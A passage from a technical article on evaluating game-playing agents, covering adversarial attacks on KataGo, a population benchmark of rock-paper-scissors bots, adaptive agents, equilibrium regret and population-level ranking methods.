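In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games, the cyclic adversary's estimated probability of success was 24 per cent against this network, down from 70 per cent against a purely convolutional one. However, recorded games are a fixed attack, and Tseng and colleagues found fixed attacks easy to defend against. A new adversary trained against the new network is a harder test.

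KataGo's main developer, David Wu, says in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. He still considers the problem unsolved, since groups of stones can interact in too many ways to cover with examples. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of downloadable versions, mentions further training on blind spots during 2025. KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, so the win rates in the table apply to older versions. The vision-transformer test suggests that changing the type of network alone is not enough to remove the weakness.

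### Forty-three bots for repeated rock-paper-scissors

The best response to a Go program can only be approximated, so a simpler game is useful for studying the trade-off between winning and exploitability. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses matches of 1,000 rounds, so a player can study the opponent's earlier choices. The population consists of 43 hand-written bots from programming contests in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak. One always plays rock, another follows the digits of pi, and another plays whatever beats the opponent's last move. Iocaine Powder, which won the first contest, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, accounts for how the opponent might be predicting Iocaine Powder's own moves, and follows whichever method would have worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second, extends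 this approach with more predictors.

The benchmark reports two scores. Population return is an agent's average winnings per match against a bot drawn at random, at one point per round won and minus one per round lost. Within-population exploitability is the average amount that the agent loses to whichever bot does best against it. Subtracting the second from the first gives an aggregate score:

| Player | Population return | Exploitability within the population | Aggregate |
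|---|---|---|---|
| **Greenberg** | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| **Iocaine Powder** | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| **PopRL** | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| **Biopic** | 196 | 37 | 160 |
| **Language model (Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters)** | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| **Phasenbott** | 232 | 112 | 121 |
| **Random choice** | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| **Always rock** | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

Phasenbott has a higher return than Biopic but a far worse result against its most dangerous opponent, so their order depends on how much weight each score gets. The aggregate weights them equally, a choice that does not follow from the game. R-NaD, a learning method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, produced policies that were hard to exploit, losing at most 20 to 40 points per match on average to any bot. But they won almost nothing from the weak bots and scored slightly below random choice overall.

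Random choice should have an exploitability of exactly zero. Its 9 points in this column come from taking the largest of 43 noisy averages. The score of a random match has a standard deviation of about 26, so an average over 50 matches has a standard error of 3.7, and the largest of 43 such averages would be about 8 by chance alone. Differences of a few points in this column may therefore be noise.

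A more serious problem is that an opponent outside the population may beat an agent by more than any opponent in it does. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each bot and recorded the most that any of them won. On average, a bot lost 420 points to the most successful program, compared with 316 to its toughest opponent among the other bots. Even these programs did not always win as much as possible. For any bot that uses no randomness, there is an opponent that predicts every move and wins all 1,000 rounds.

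Researchers can also use the population to test agents against unfamiliar opponents. A learning program that trained against all 43 bots reached a return of about 220. When it trained against 33 bots and was tested against the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130 across 50 different splits. PopRL, the best of the learning agents, trained against the bots it was scored on as well as a copy of itself, so its return of 258 probably overstates how well it would do against unfamiliar bots.

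Testing against held-out opponents still shows only how an agent does against similar opponents. All the bots came from the same contests, and many use related methods. A network trained to predict the moves of 30 bots was right 56 per cent of the time in games among the remaining 13, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. An opponent built on an entirely different idea could be harder to handle.

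### Agents that adapt during a match

In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, Rock is one move with one payoff against each alternative. The program Iocaine Powder plays rock against one opponent and paper against another, and changes its approach when it starts losing. The meta-game can still treat the program as a single choice if that choice is its whole rule for responding to past rounds, but the payoff then depends on the length of the match. An agent that needs 200 rounds to recognise an opponent may do well in a 1,000-round match and badly in a 100-round match.

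Adapting also creates new openings for an opponent. One learner in the benchmark, called SAOL, adjusts its probabilities throughout each match. Lanctot and colleagues gave it increasing amounts of recent history to use as context:

| Rounds of history used as context | Population return | Exploitability within the population |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 67 | 35 |
| **1** | 178 | 91 |
| **2** | 171 | 155 |

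Taking the last round into account greatly increased the learner's winnings, but taking the last two into account increased only its worst loss. With two rounds there are 81 possible contexts, so the learner has much less experience of each.

Luo and colleagues include adaptation in their meta-game of pricing algorithms, where each strategy combines a type of starting policy with a rule for updating it, such as a fast or slow learning rate. Without updating, two policies that had trained separately could earn less than firms do under ordinary competition. The equilibrium put more weight on starting policies that were already hard to exploit when play lasted 3,000 rounds (about a month of price changes every 15 minutes) than when it lasted 10,000.

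If an agent remembers earlier matches, a payoff table may not describe it at all. Its result against a given opponent depends on whom it has already met, so the same pairing could give different results at different times. Exploitability also assumes that the agent stays fixed while an opponent searches for its weaknesses. The adversaries in Go, for example, trained against frozen copies of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might defend itself by continuing to update while an attacker is still learning.

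### Regret against the equilibrium

Researchers can get closer to exploitability without leaving the table by asking how an agent does against the table's own equilibrium. If σ* is a symmetric equilibrium of the meta-game, the Nash-equilibrium regret of agent *j* is

*u*(σ*, σ*) − *u*(*j*, σ*),

which is what a player loses by using *j* while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game the first term is zero, so the regret is just the Nash averaging rating with its sign reversed. The measure adds more in general-sum games, where agents can do badly by failing to cooperate as well as by losing.

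Regret and average score can rank policies very differently, as Luo and colleagues found for two firms with unequal costs. For the firm with higher costs, a competitive starting policy with a fast learning rate had the best average against the rival's ten options, scoring 10.1 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 the monopoly profit. A collusive policy with a slow learning rate averaged only 3.1, but it had no regret, while the competitive one had a regret of 0.014 in profit per round. In equilibrium the low-cost rival nearly always chose a competitive policy with a slow learning rate, so results against its other options hardly mattered.

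*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same regret to rank training algorithms on negotiation games. Because an algorithm can produce a different agent with each random seed, the framework averages results over many combinations of seeds and uses the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. This prevents one lucky training run from deciding the ranking, but the equilibrium still consists only of agents that these algorithms happened to produce. An agent can therefore have zero regret and still lose to a strategy outside the population, as Rock does to Paper when the population contains only Rock and Scissors.

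### Adding new opponents and comparing whole populations

The most direct remedy is to train the missing opponents. Policy-space response oracles, a family of training methods, do this in rounds. In each round, they find an equilibrium of the current table, train a best response to it and add that agent to the population. If the population starts with Rock and Scissors, the equilibrium is to always play Rock, so the best response is Paper. Once Paper is added, the equilibrium is an even mixture of all three, which no strategy can beat.

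In a large game, such a process may never reach that point. In Go, nine rounds of attack and defence did not exhaust the ring attacks, although that procedure trained against the latest adversary instead of an equilibrium. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

New opponents can also make a ranking less useful. Suppose that we add the cyclic adversary to a table containing KataGo and a human amateur, that KataGo always beats the amateur, and that the amateur always beats the adversary. Nash averaging then ties all three, with weights of about 0.34 for KataGo, 0.34 for the adversary and 0.32 for the amateur. The tie correctly reflects the cycle but hides how much stronger KataGo is than the amateur in normal play. Reporting results against the ordinary population separately from results against trained adversaries avoids this problem. An adversary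 built to beat one program also puts that program at a disadvantage relative to programs that nobody has attacked. Attacking every agent with the same budget reduces this disadvantage.

When researchers compare training methods that each produce many agents, they can rank whole populations instead of individuals. David Balduzzi and a different group of co-authors proposed relative population performance for this purpose in 2019. One player chooses a mixture *p* of agents from the first population and the other a mixture *q* from the second. If *A* holds the results of every agent in the first against every agent in the second, the measure is the value of this zero-sum game:

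max over *p*, min over *q*, of Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ*A*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ.

A positive value means that some mixture of agents from the first population wins on average against any agent in the second. Adding an agent cannot lower a population's performance, because the mixture can leave it out. Copies of existing agents therefore make no difference, and having many weak agents does not help the other side.

Populations can still beat each other in a circle. A population of Rock and Scissors beats a population of Paper and Scissors by an average of one third of a point per game. Paper and Scissors beats Rock and Paper by the same margin, and so does Rock and Paper against Rock and Scissors. A population with all three strategies does not lose to any of these pairs.
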